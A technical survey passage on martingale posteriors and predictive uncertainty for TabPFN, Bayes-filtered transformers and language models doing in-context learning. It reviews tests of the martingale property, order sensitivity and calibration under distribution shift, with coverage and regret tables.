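The predictive rule replaces a prior and a model of the data, so any error in it carries over to the posterior. More repetitions reduce sampling error but do not correct errors in the rule. The quantity being estimated does not have to be a parameter of the rule. It can be the slope of the best-fitting line, for example, which is well defined even if the true relationship is curved. But the quantity must converge as the simulated population grows, and the simulation must be long enough to get close to the limit.

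If the rule makes exact Bayesian predictions, the method gives the ordinary posterior, by a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten measurements of an unknown mean, where the prior and the noise both have variance 1. The exact posterior has mean 1.84 and variance 1/11. They repeatedly simulated 1,000 further measurements, and the distribution of the final estimates closely matched this posterior.

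Stopping the simulation too early makes the posterior too narrow. For a mean, $T$ simulated observations after $n$ real ones capture about $T/(n+T)$ of the posterior variance. This is 99% in the example above, but only 71% with 200 real observations and 500 simulated ones.

The simplest predictive rule is the Bayesian bootstrap, which picks the next observation at random from all those so far, including simulated ones. After 3 heads in 10 tosses, the next toss is heads with probability 0.3, and the share of heads in a long simulation has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.14. This rule has the martingale property (the current prediction equals the average of the next ones), but it never produces a value missing from the data, so after ten heads in a row it predicts only heads, with no uncertainty.

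### Replacing TabPFN after the first prediction

Nagler and Rügamer (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, tested whether TabPFN has the martingale property. They gave it 25 values from a skewed distribution and let it simulate up to 1,000 more. With the martingale property, the average predictive distribution would have stayed the same, but it first became wider and then more skewed.

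They therefore use TabPFN only for the initial prediction at a chosen input. A simpler rule, based on a Gaussian copula, then updates this prediction after each simulated output. Let $P_{k-1}(y)$ be the predicted probability that the output is at most $y$, and let $y_k$ be the value drawn from this prediction. The update is

$$P_k(y)=(1-\alpha_k)\,P_{k-1}(y)+\alpha_k\,H_\rho\big(P_{k-1}(y),P_{k-1}(y_k)\big).$$

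The function $H_\rho$ is the conditional distribution of one Gaussian variable given another with correlation $\rho$, rescaled to fit the current prediction. If the current prediction is a standard normal distribution, $\rho=0.8$ and the drawn value is 1, then $H_\rho$ is a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. The update mixes $H_\rho$ into the current prediction with a small weight $\alpha_k$, which by default is about 2 divided by the number of real and simulated observations so far.

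The update has the martingale property because averaging $H_\rho$ over all values the model could draw gives back the old prediction. In the example, the means have variance 0.64 across draws, and adding the remaining 0.36 gives the original variance of 1. Nagler and Rügamer use this property to prove that every simulation converges to a limiting distribution, and they bound how far that limit can be from the initial prediction.

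This method's weakness is that its simulation doesn't use TabPFN's response to new data. For a roughly Gaussian prediction, the default weights make the epistemic variance about $4\rho^2/n$ times the predicted variance, or 2.6% with 100 rows and $\rho=0.8$. Because the fixed update rule adds no information to the one-step prediction, two inputs with the same predicted distribution get the same epistemic uncertainty, even if one lies among many noisy observations and the other in a gap between precise ones.

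The method still did well in a simulation study with 30 input variables, of which 1, 3 or 10 affected the output. Its 90% intervals covered the true effects 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 67% to 94% when TabPFN made every prediction. It took less than 10 minutes on a laptop, while simulating with TabPFN took more than 15 hours on a graphics processor.

On six real datasets, 90% intervals from simulations with TabPFN alone covered the target value only 27% to 65% of the time, because their centres drifted away from the initial prediction. However, the true median at a given input is unknown in real data, and Nagler and Rügamer describe the target value as "the predicted quantile". If TabPFN supplied that value, the test favours a method that stays close to TabPFN's initial prediction.

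### TabMGP

Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *TabMGP*, keep TabPFN for the whole simulation. Since TabPFN predicts outputs but not inputs, they choose new inputs by the Bayesian bootstrap. One posterior sample takes four steps:

1. Start with the real table.
2. Pick an input row at random from those in the table so far, and draw an output for it from TabPFN's prediction.
3. Add the new row to the table, and repeat the previous step until there are 500 simulated rows.
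4. Fit a linear or logistic regression to all the rows, and record its coefficients.

They repeat this 100 times. Each sample takes about 70 seconds for classification and 200 seconds for regression, although the simulations can run in parallel.

No theorem guarantees that the coefficients converge, so Ng and colleagues propose three checks. The average distance between the simulated coefficients and the original estimate should level off above zero as the simulation gets longer. The posterior's credible sets should contain the true coefficients at the stated rate. The posterior should also narrow around the true coefficients as the number of real rows grows. An analyst with a single dataset can run only the first check directly, because the other two require repeated datasets or known true coefficients.

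The main experiments used 100 small datasets from each of 11 synthetic and 19 real data sources. For the real sources, the "true" coefficients were those fitted to the full dataset. The table gives the coverage of joint 95% sets for all the coefficients, with their size in brackets. Size is the sum of the coefficients' posterior variances, so smaller is better if coverage is adequate. The copula column uses Fong and colleagues' original version, which does not start from TabPFN.

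| Data | Rows | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap | Copula | Bayes, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 20 | 1.00 (0.45) | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.99 (0.35) | 1.00 (1.29) |
| Concrete strength | 100 | 0.91 (0.06) | 0.80 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.12) | 1.00 (0.10) |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 50 | 0.95 (0.13) | 0.77 (0.09) | 0.63 (0.08) | 0.99 (0.22) |
| Abalone age | 20 | 0.97 (0.95) | 0.66 (0.69) | 0.94 (0.98) | 0.98 (1.62) |
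| Synthetic logistic | 100 | 0.84 (1.30) | 0.83 (1.96) | 1.00 (2.72) | 0.99 (1.94) |
| Blood donation | 50 | 0.87 (1.07) | 0.95 (2.51) | 1.00 (5.40) | 1.00 (2.06) |
| Telescope signals | 50 | 0.99 (5.96) | 0.99 (10.66) | 1.00 (50.69) | 1.00 (9.39) |
| Wine quality | 200 | 0.93 (11.04) | 0.79 (39.75) | Not tested | 0.98 (33.10) |

TabMGP reached at least 95% coverage on 22 of the 30 sources, and its lowest coverage was 78%. Its sets were often much smaller than those of the other methods with good coverage.

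The last column comes from an appendix. The Bayesian baseline in the main text used the data both to set the prior and to update it, which roughly halves the posterior variance. It covered the wine coefficients only 9% of the time. With a wide prior that doesn't depend on the data, coverage was at least 96% on every source, though the sets were never smaller than TabMGP's. So TabMGP's advantage over ordinary Bayesian regression is smaller sets rather than more reliable coverage.

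TabMGP's low coverage on the synthetic logistic problems may be partly due to short simulations. With 100 real rows and 500 simulated ones, even an exact predictive rule would capture only about 83% of the posterior variance. For a Gaussian posterior over 11 coefficients, this shortfall alone would reduce the coverage of a 95% set to about 87%. In the paper's tests of longer simulations, coverage and set size mostly stabilised by 750 simulated rows.

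In the simulations, when the real rows had too little variety, TabPFN's outputs sometimes made the regression unstable, and its coefficients jumped or diverged. The first check can catch these failures.

### A weaker condition than the martingale property

Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, show that predictions can converge even if the martingale property does not hold exactly. The drift is the difference between the current prediction and the expected next prediction. A sequence is almost conditionally identically distributed (a.c.i.d.) if the drift at each step $n$, measured in total variation distance, stays below some bound $\xi_n$. If the expected sum of these bounds over all steps is finite, the predictions converge and the sequence becomes exchangeable in the limit. A bound of $1/n^2$ meets this condition, but a bound of $1/n$ does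 not. Several useful methods, including some kernel estimators, have drift but satisfy the weaker condition.

Ng and colleagues checked this condition for TabPFN on 100 rows of synthetic yes-or-no data with two input variables. For each of ten inputs, they gave all future rows that same input, simulated up to about 1,000 outputs and added up the size of the drift. The total kept growing instead of levelling off, which suggests that TabPFN violates the weaker condition too.

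However, this evidence is weak. By the end of the simulations, the drift was too small to distinguish from rounding error. The test adds up absolute values, so rounding errors accumulate even if the model has no drift. A finite simulation also cannot establish whether an infinite sum converges. Nagler and Rügamer's test is more convincing because the average prediction changed visibly.

### Is the martingale property necessary?

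Nagler and Rügamer write that the procedure gives "meaningless results" without the martingale property. Ng and colleagues reply that the property is sufficient but not necessary, because the procedure only needs the predictions to converge. Battiston and Cappello also consider convergence the essential requirement. Two simple rules from earlier sections show that neither the martingale property nor convergence ensures a sensible posterior.

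The halfway rule moves its probability of heads halfway towards each new outcome. It has the martingale property, but even after 50 heads in 100 tosses, its posterior for the long-run share of heads would put all its probability on 0 and 1.

Multiplying every probability of heads in Laplace's rule by 0.99 breaks the martingale property. The predictions still converge, but their limit is zero whatever the data. The modified rule still meets Battiston and Cappello's condition because its total expected drift is only 0.495, the initial probability of heads.

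The martingale property guarantees that the posterior is centred on the current prediction, but not that it has the right width. Convergence guarantees only that a posterior exists. Exchangeability is stronger than both, since it makes the posterior exactly Bayesian for some prior.

In practice, the effect of the drift over the simulation depends mainly on its size relative to the width of the posterior. Suppose that after 100 real tosses, the shrunken version of Laplace's rule predicts heads with probability 50%. After 500 simulated tosses, its average prediction is 49.1%, while the posterior standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, so the drift would barely affect coverage. This supports Ng and colleagues' view that a model can violate the property and still be useful.

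The example also shows a weakness of their first check. Extending the simulation from 500 to 1,000 tosses lowers the average prediction by only another 0.3 points, so the path would look stable even though its limit is zero. A stable path is good evidence about simulations of roughly that length, but not about the limit that defines the martingale posterior.

The two groups measured different things, so their results for TabPFN do not necessarily conflict. Nagler and Rügamer estimated the median output at one input, where a local error in TabPFN's predictions has its full effect. TabMGP estimates regression coefficients, which average over all the inputs, so local errors can partly cancel. Its final regression also includes the real rows, which make up 29% of the data when there are 200 of them.

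Each method also does worse on the other group's task. When Ng and colleagues adapted the copula method that starts from TabPFN to regression coefficients, its coverage was 99% or 100% on the synthetic linear problems, but only 17% on a dataset of building energy use and 67% on the concrete data, even though the method has the martingale property.

Good coverage on a chosen set of problems does not show that TabPFN's posterior is correct for any particular dataset. Coverage is an average over many datasets, so intervals that are too wide for some can offset intervals that are too narrow for others. On the synthetic linear problems, TabMGP's 95% sets contained the truth 99% to 100% of the time, so they were probably wider than necessary. The results also apply only to linear and logistic coefficients, and to a version of TabPFN trained only on synthetic data. Ng and colleagues excluded later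 versions tuned on real datasets.

A more direct test is possible when the correct posterior is known. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained small transformers on such problems and simulated from them. Simulations from a model trained on coin tosses gave a posterior close to the exact one after 5 ones and 27 zeros, and recovered the prior used in training when the model was given no data.

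Aswadi and colleagues also trained a transformer on linear regression with only eight possible sets of coefficients. On tasks with these coefficients, its simulated posterior closely matched the exact one. On tasks with other coefficients, the simulated posterior matched neither the posterior for the eight sets nor the posterior for the wider population they came from. The researchers could not tell whether the transformer had learned some other posterior or whether its predictions were too inconsistent for the simulation to be valid. Separating these explanations would require a computationally practical test of the convergence conditions, and no such test yet exists for trained transformers.

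### Measuring how predictions have changed

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, avoid simulation by looking at how the model's predictions changed as the real data arrived. Let $g_k$ be the predicted probability of some event after $k$ observations. Their predictive central limit theorem says that, under certain conditions, the posterior for the limiting probability is approximately Gaussian, with mean $g_n$ and variance

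$$\frac{V_n}{n},\qquad V_n=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n k^2\,(g_k-g_{k-1})^2.$$

PFN-TS, the bandit method described earlier, weights squared changes in the same way, but Fortini and colleagues add a theorem and use a prediction after every observation.

For a coin with probability $p$ of heads, if the prediction is the share of heads so far, the estimated variance after $n$ tosses is about $p(1-p)/n$. With 60 heads in 200 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.032, which agrees with the exact posterior under a uniform prior.

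The theorem allows some drift, and positive and negative drifts can cancel, but the total remaining drift must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the rate at which the posterior narrows. The shrunken version of Laplace's rule fails this condition because its remaining drift shrinks far too slowly.

Fortini and colleagues found that two small transformers trained on coin tosses behaved consistently with these conditions, though the one with less training still showed some bias. They did not test the conditions on TabPFN, for which an earlier test of a stricter condition was inconclusive because of random error in estimating the drift. They also had to assume that TabPFN's posterior narrows at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$.

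They then measured the coverage of 95% intervals from TabPFN on synthetic problems with ten input variables, using 50 datasets for each result. The table gives coverage at single inputs, with the interval width in brackets.

| Data | Rows | Predictive limit theorem | TabPFN, then copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 0.97 (0.39) | 0.98 (0.85) |
| Linear | 1,000 | 1.00 (0.25) | 1.00 (0.55) |
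| Poisson counts | 200 | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.30 (0.10) |
| Poisson counts | 1,000 | 0.98 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.00) |

The copula method failed on count data, probably because its smooth Gaussian updates suit continuous outputs. The new method was more reliable, but its intervals did not narrow as the theory predicts. On the linear problem, five times as much data should have reduced their width from 0.39 to 0.17, but reduced it only to 0.25. On the count data, the intervals became wider. Bands meant to cover the truth at every tested input at once did worse with little data. On the count problem, they succeeded only 48% of the time with 200 rows, compared with 96% with 1,000.

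The method also depends on the order of the data, even though TabPFN's predictions do not. If all the rows of one class come first, the early predictions hardly change and the estimated uncertainty is too small. Fortini and colleagues therefore shuffle the rows. They must also run TabPFN on every prefix of the table. A version with a causal mask would greatly reduce this computation.

A more serious problem arises far from the data. In the running Gaussian process example, repeated observations at $x=0$ barely change the prediction at $x=5$, so the formula would give almost no epistemic uncertainty there. But without measurement noise, all the uncertainty at $x=5$ is epistemic, and one observation there would remove it. Fortini and colleagues saw the same pattern with TabPFN on two synthetic classification problems. Far from the data, TabPFN gave every class about the same probability, and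 their method classified nearly all of this uncertainty as noise.

They suggest that this could help a search that should stay near known examples, such as one for stable molecules. But it could mislead someone deciding where to collect data. The method estimates what the model would learn from more data from the same source, so it can miss what a measurement somewhere new would reveal.

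## Language models given examples in a prompt

A general language model lacks the safeguards of the models discussed so far. It reads examples as text, with positional encodings and a causal mask, and it learned from documents in which order usually matters. Several researchers have nevertheless argued that it performs approximate Bayesian inference on the examples in its prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this claim in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by checking whether language models satisfy the martingale property.

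### A trial with missing patients

Their motivating example is a trial of a new headache drug with 100 patients, half of whom take ibuprofen instead. After 50 patients, the company wants to know whether to stop early. It gives a language model the 50 records, has the model generate the other 50 one at a time, and checks whether the completed trial favours the new drug. It repeats this many times.

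The patients a model generates give it no new information about real patients, so generating them should not change its predictions on average. Falck and colleagues call such a change an "introspective hallucination", because the model has created information from nothing. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies the same concern to social science, where language models sometimes replace human participants.

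### Three tests

In each test, the language model continues a list of $n$ observed values with $m$ simulated ones. For the first two tests, Falck and colleagues usually generated 200 continuations and shuffled the observed values each time.

- The first test subtracts the average of the second half of each continuation from the average of the first half. A consistent difference means that the predictions drift.
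- The second test multiplies each simulated value by the difference between the next value and one several steps later. The products should average zero, because a value should be equally informative about both. A model that tends to alternate between heads and tails fails.
- The third test estimates the unknown parameter, such as the coin's chance of heads, from each continuation and measures the spread of the estimates. Four times as many observations should halve this spread.

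For comparison, they ran the same procedures on an exact Bayesian model, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

A model can fail the first test in a way that matters little in practice. With 50 observed tosses of a fair coin and 200 continuations of 100 tosses, the test detects a drift of about 1.4 percentage points between the two halves of the continuations. The posterior standard deviation is about 7 points, so a model with a drift of 2 points would fail the test, but the drift would barely affect an interval for the chance of heads.

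The second test is more directly relevant to uncertainty. The posterior variance, about 0.005 here, equals the average product of two future tosses minus the square of their mean. An error of 0.005 in that average product could double the estimated variance or reduce it to zero.

### The models of 2024

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced all five. The coin-toss prompts stated that the tosses were independent and that the chance of heads was fixed but unknown.

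After 50 observed tosses, most models passed the first two tests over 25 simulated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 simulated tosses. When the open models simulated 1,000 tosses after 100 observed ones, the simulations drifted steadily towards heads.

For Gaussian data with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the tests. But GPT-3.5's simulated values had a variance of 0.71, when the noise alone should have given them a variance of at least 1. So a model can pass these tests and still make predictions that are too narrow.

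The third experiment used short patient records written in words. Each record stated whether a patient had a fever and whether they had a new disease, which was more common among patients with a fever. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both showed violations.

For coin tosses, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, measured by the spread of their estimates, also fell more slowly with more data than Bayesian learning requires. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain this. GPT-3.5's estimates were too close together after few observations, which would require a strong prior near the true value, but such a prior would also keep them close together with more data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

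GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models trained to follow requests (instruction tuning), generally did worst. This suggests that instruction tuning may worsen the problem, but the models also differed in other ways. Fine-tuning a small GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses improved its results, though it still failed some tests. This fits the finding in the previous section that small transformers trained only on coin tosses can give nearly exact posteriors.

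### What a failed test means

By the chain rule, a language model's one-step predictions define a single joint distribution over texts, and continuing a text is ordinary conditioning in that distribution. A failed test shows only that the tosses are not exchangeable under that distribution. Falck and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a model that fails does not follow any reasonable notion of conditional probability.

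Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses, half of them heads. It gives each new toss a 50% chance of heads, but it also assumes a 1% chance at each step that the text turns into an unbroken run of heads. The next toss then has a 50.5% chance of heads, and the hundredth new toss has an 82% chance. These predictions are coherent and might even be sensible for text from the internet, where lists sometimes turn into something else. But they are useless to the drug company, which knows that its patients are exchangeable and needs a model that uses this fact.

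Falck and colleagues expected such rare deviations to dominate long simulations, so they kept most simulations short and removed outlying ones before computing the first two tests. The failures on those tests are therefore unlikely to come from a few outlying simulations.

The tests apply only to data whose order is known not to matter. In a story or a conversation, the next sentence and the one after it should have different distributions, so a violation there would not indicate a fault. Falck and colleagues deliberately used simple artificial data, and their results don't show how often the problem affects everyday uses of language models.

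### Tests on later models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found violations in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Because the question had only a few possible answers, they could read the exact probabilities from the model.

In Kim and colleagues' example with Llama 3.1, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. Both models are small, so the results may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

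They propose two ways to reduce the drift. Seeding samples a few answers independently with an ordinary prompt and adds them to the context before the repeated answering starts. Fine-tuning trains the model so that its early predictions match its later ones. Both reduced the drift, and combining them worked best. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

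| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 | 3.04 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 | 1.52 |
| Repeated answers, 5 seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned, 5 seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.79 |

Without seeds, the repeated answers were much less accurate than a direct answer, so the distribution the model settles into is not necessarily better. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding leaves the average final belief unchanged, but the rise in accuracy from 50% to 78% contradicts this. Their argument requires the seeds to follow the same distribution as the repeated answers, but the seeds come from a different prompt.

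Seeding also reduced drift but nearly doubled the calibration error compared with a direct answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee calibration. A more basic problem is that a model's repeated answers are not observations, so their spread shows how much the answers vary, which may have little to do with what the model would learn from real evidence.

*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a different test, for models that reason before they answer. It checks whether a model's belief before reasoning predicts how reasoning changes that belief. This would be the case if beliefs above 50% tended to rise and those below tended to fall, and it should not happen if only new evidence drives the update. The test is meant to detect entrenched opinions and does not involve exchangeable data.

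### Bayesian on average over orders

Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer. Falck and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2021), who found that order alone could move a model's accuracy on text classification from near the best known to the level of random guessing.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that such sensitivity is compatible with nearly Bayesian prediction. Let $b$ be the exact Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples are in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q_g$ over orders. Then

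$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\big[\log\bar q(y)-\mathbb{E}_g\log q_g(y)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the average loss from using a single order. The last term is the part of this loss that averaging over orders would remove, and it is never negative. It is the single-prediction counterpart of the KL gap for a whole sequence.

This identity holds for every model, so the claim about language models depends on measurements. With 256 coin tosses in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 0.014 nats per prediction with a single order. Its average over orders was within about 0.002 nats of the Bayesian prediction. For sequences of four symbols, the single-order loss was 0.027 nats.

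These results are less impressive than they sound, because predicting the observed frequencies is also nearly Bayesian after 256 examples. With only four examples of four symbols, the averaged prediction was about 0.08 nats from the Bayesian one. It was much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies, but raw frequencies are a weak baseline because they give unseen symbols a probability of zero. The evidence shows that the model smooths its counts sensibly, but not that it has a consistent posterior.

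Log loss can also hide large differences between orders of the examples. Suppose the correct probability is 60%, and the model gives 50% for one order and 70% for another. The average prediction is correct, and using a single order adds only 0.021 nats to the expected log loss on average. But a doctor who treats patients when the probability is above 65% would make opposite decisions for the two orders, and the correct average is little help if the doctor uses only one prompt.

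A model can have low loss on real data and still drift in simulations. The shrunken version of Laplace's rule from earlier sections loses only about 0.00005 nats when the right probability is 50%, but its simulations drift towards zero heads. Chlon and colleagues measured predictions from given examples, while Falck and colleagues let models add their own outputs, so the two sets of results are compatible.

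### Where the order dependence comes from

Chlon and colleagues restarted Qwen2.5's position numbering at each example, without retraining the model. On a Bayesian prediction task, this reduced the variance between orderings of the examples by a factor of 21 but raised the log loss by 0.020. On another task, where the first example carried special meaning, the same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66, so position information helps the model when order matters.

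Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers with and without positional encodings. They conclude that the encodings cause the sensitivity to order, because the models without them were invariant up to rounding error. But a causal mask also makes order matter, so removing the encodings alone would not make an ordinary language model invariant.

### Averaging over orders

Averaging predictions over several random orders of the examples is the simplest way to reduce the effect of order, but its benefit varies. Chlon and colleagues averaged over 16 orders of eight examples on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. This lowered Qwen2.5's log loss by only 0.0023 and had no clear effect on accuracy. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order, so order was not the main cause of the errors.

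The gain was larger on multiple-choice questions based on school mathematics, where averaging over eight orders lowered the log loss from 1.54 to 1.49. When the prompt contained passages of evidence in arbitrary order, averaging gained 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5 but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1. Averaging over sixteen orders takes roughly sixteen times the computation, so it makes sense to try a few orders first and see how much the answers differ.

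Forward simulation needs no extra predictions, because shuffling the context before each new output has the same effect as averaging over its orderings. However, shuffling prevents the model from reusing its stored keys and values. Averaging ensures only that the order of the context doesn't affect predictions, and the simulation can still drift. Averaging is also unsuitable when order carries information, as in a patient's medical history.

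### Variational uncertainty decomposition

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* simulates the output at an extra input and uses the target's remaining uncertainty as an upper bound on the aleatoric part. With language models, it tries several extra inputs, one at a time, and keeps the lowest bound.

The bound on the noise depends heavily on the choice of extra input. In the running example with noise, the total variance at $x=1$ is 0.766, of which 0.1 is noise. A simulated measurement at $x=5$ gives almost no information about $x=1$, so the bound stays at 0.766, while one at $x=1$ itself lowers it to 0.187. The method therefore usually tries inputs close to the target, and for questions in words it has a language model rephrase the question.

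Keeping the lowest bound is risky because language models are not exactly Bayesian. If an extra input makes the model overconfident, the method will select it. To reduce this risk, the method averages each prediction over several orderings of the examples and discards extra inputs that change the target's average prediction too much, which amounts to a one-step martingale test. However, the threshold is relative, so the method always keeps some of the inputs that cause the smallest changes, even if all the changes are large.

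On simple synthetic problems, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low near the examples, higher in the gaps between them and lower when the prompt contained more examples, as it should be. Because the method simulates a measurement near the target, it can detect high epistemic uncertainty far from the data. This is an advantage over the method in the previous section that uses only past changes in predictions.

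The researchers also tested the method on a bandit problem with five buttons. The best button gives a reward with probability $p+0.1$ and the others with probability $p-0.1$. At each of 200 steps, the agent chooses the button whose predicted reward plus a multiple of its variance is highest. The table compares using the total variance with using only the epistemic part, for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Regret is per step and can be at most 0.2.

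| $p$ | Multiple | Mean regret, total | Mean regret, epistemic | Worst 3 of 10 runs, total | Worst 3 of 10 runs, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.196 | 0.147 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.124 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.198 | 0.149 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.199 | 0.140 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.076 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.092 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.151 | 0.092 | 0.195 | 0.135 |

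Using epistemic variance mainly prevented very bad runs, in which the agent settled on a poor button. Its effect on mean regret was mixed, and ten runs are too few to confirm small differences. The total-variance figures in the third row cannot both be right, because if the worst three runs averaged 0.198, the mean over all ten would be at least 0.059. A standard bandit rule without a language model had a mean regret of 0.094 for every $p$, so the language model clearly helped only in some settings.

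In another test, the researchers used uncertainty to detect questions from an unfamiliar dataset. Epistemic uncertainty detected them better than total uncertainty did for four of six pairs of datasets, but worse than chance for three of the six.

### Dependence on a proxy model

The researchers compared their method with martingale posteriors, which require the user to choose a statistical model, or proxy, to fit to the simulated data. They tried four proxies and measured how far each one's total uncertainty was from the total uncertainty of the language model's own predictions. The table shows this distance for Qwen2.5 14B on two synthetic classification problems.

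| Proxy model | Logistic data | Two crescents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| Quadratic | 3.62 | 2.80 |
| Cubic | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| Kernel-based | 7.82 | 1.53 |

The kernel-based model was the worst choice for the first problem and the best for the second. Even on the logistic data, which came from a linear model, the linear proxy was not the closest. This is a serious weakness when the aim is to explain the language model's own uncertainty about a prediction. It matters less when the user wants a particular quantity, such as the slope of the best-fitting line, because the choice of model is then part of the question.

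Variational decomposition avoids the proxy but still requires many predictions. Decomposing the uncertainty of one answer takes 460 predictions when the question has two possible answers and the method uses 15 extra inputs and 10 orders. Most of these predictions can run in parallel, unlike the steps of a forward simulation.

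## Calibration when the test task differs from the training tasks

Exchangeability and the martingale property require a model's predictions to be consistent with one another, not to suit the test task. A model can satisfy both exactly and still give intervals that miss the true value, because its uncertainty reflects the tasks it was trained on.

### Coherent but badly calibrated

Suppose a network was trained only on smooth functions drawn from the running example's Gaussian process, and that it outputs the exact posterior predictive distribution. A user gives it four noiseless values of the periodic function $\cos(2\pi x)$, at $x=0$, 1, 2 and 3. The function completes a full cycle between consecutive inputs, so all four values are 1. At $x=1.5$ the network predicts a mean of 0.965 with a standard deviation of 0.100, which gives a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.16. The true value is −1, almost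 20 standard deviations below the mean.

This prediction is coherent, since it follows from the prior by Bayes' rule and does not depend on the order of the points. It is also calibrated over functions from the training distribution, where 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. But calibration is an average over a collection of tasks, and the periodic function does not come from the training distribution. The 2022 TNPs probably scored poorly on periodic functions for the same reason.

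*Position* (2025), which argues for wider use of PFNs, describes them as making Bayesian predictions for one particular prior. That prior is the training distribution, as produced by the program that generated the training data. It is much harder to inspect than a Gaussian process prior, which a user can read off the kernel.

### Can more data correct the prior?

More data eventually correct a poor prior if the prior gives some probability to functions close to the true one. Otherwise, more data can make the predictions more confident without making them better.

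In the earlier bag of coins, half land heads 90% of the time and half 10%. If a model with this prior is given a fair coin and sees 53 heads and 47 tails, its odds in favour of a 90% coin are $9^6$, or about 530,000 to 1, so it gives the next toss a 90% chance of heads. Predicting 90% instead of the correct 50% raises the expected log loss by 0.51 nats per toss, and further tosses do not correct the error. Laplace's rule, whose prior covers every possible chance of heads, predicts 53% from the same data.

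In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested how trained transformers perform when the test task differs from the training tasks. They trained GPT-2-style models on linear regression to predict both the mean and the standard deviation of each output. The noise level varied between tasks but was usually close to 1. On new tasks of the same kind, both predictions were close to Bayes-optimal.

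When the typical noise level was changed to 0.5, 2 or 4, the estimate from an exact Bayesian predictor with the original prior still approached the true level as examples accumulated. If the regression weights were known, for instance, its estimate for a true level of 4 would reach about 2.5 after 20 examples and 3.4 after 100. The transformers deviated from this predictor, especially when the change was large. A model trained on 65,536 tasks deviated less than one trained on 4,096.

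Liu and colleagues conclude that the transformers do not perform Bayesian inference on shifted tasks, but the transformers may be performing it with a different prior. Liu and colleagues' Bayesian predictor has a prior that allows every positive noise level, whereas the transformers trained on a finite pool of tasks in which a level of 4 almost certainly never occurred. A Bayesian predictor with that pool as its prior could not infer a noise level of 4 either, just as the model with two kinds of coin cannot settle on 50%. The result shows that the uncertainty estimates were unreliable outside the training distribution, but not how the transformers computed them.

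Varying the scale of the inputs from task to task during training also made the models more robust to four new input distributions. Removing positional encodings let a model trained on at most 44 examples stay close to the optimum with up to 100, whereas a model with GPT-2's encodings became much worse beyond 44. Adding random offsets to the positions during training also helped a lot, so untrained position vectors were probably the main problem. Even without encodings, a model trained only on 45 or more examples did worse with fewer than 20.

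Later work supports the role of task diversity. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained transformers to infer $a$ and $b$ from examples and compute $ax+by$ modulo a fixed number. They varied the number of training tasks from 32 to 512, and accuracy on unseen values of $a$ and $b$ became high only at 256 tasks. Uncertainty about the network's weights fell sharply at the same point. Measuring this uncertainty requires no labelled test tasks, so it could help show when a model has begun to generalise.

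### TabPFN compared with Gaussian processes

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* compares a learned prior with an explicit one by testing TabPFN-2.5 against Gaussian processes with a standard smooth kernel, both with default settings. The tests cover six synthetic functions with 4 to 40 inputs and two real datasets. For each experimental setting, the paper reports the median result over 20 training sets.

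The main measure of uncertainty is the interval score, which is the width of a 95% interval plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The table gives scores in units of the output's standard deviation, with the width and the penalty for misses in brackets. The synthetic problems have noise of 0.005 in these units, so the best possible score on them is about 0.023.

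| Problem | Training points | Gaussian process | TabPFN-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing weight | 400 | 0.033 (0.026 + 0.007) | 0.082 (0.082 + 0.000) |
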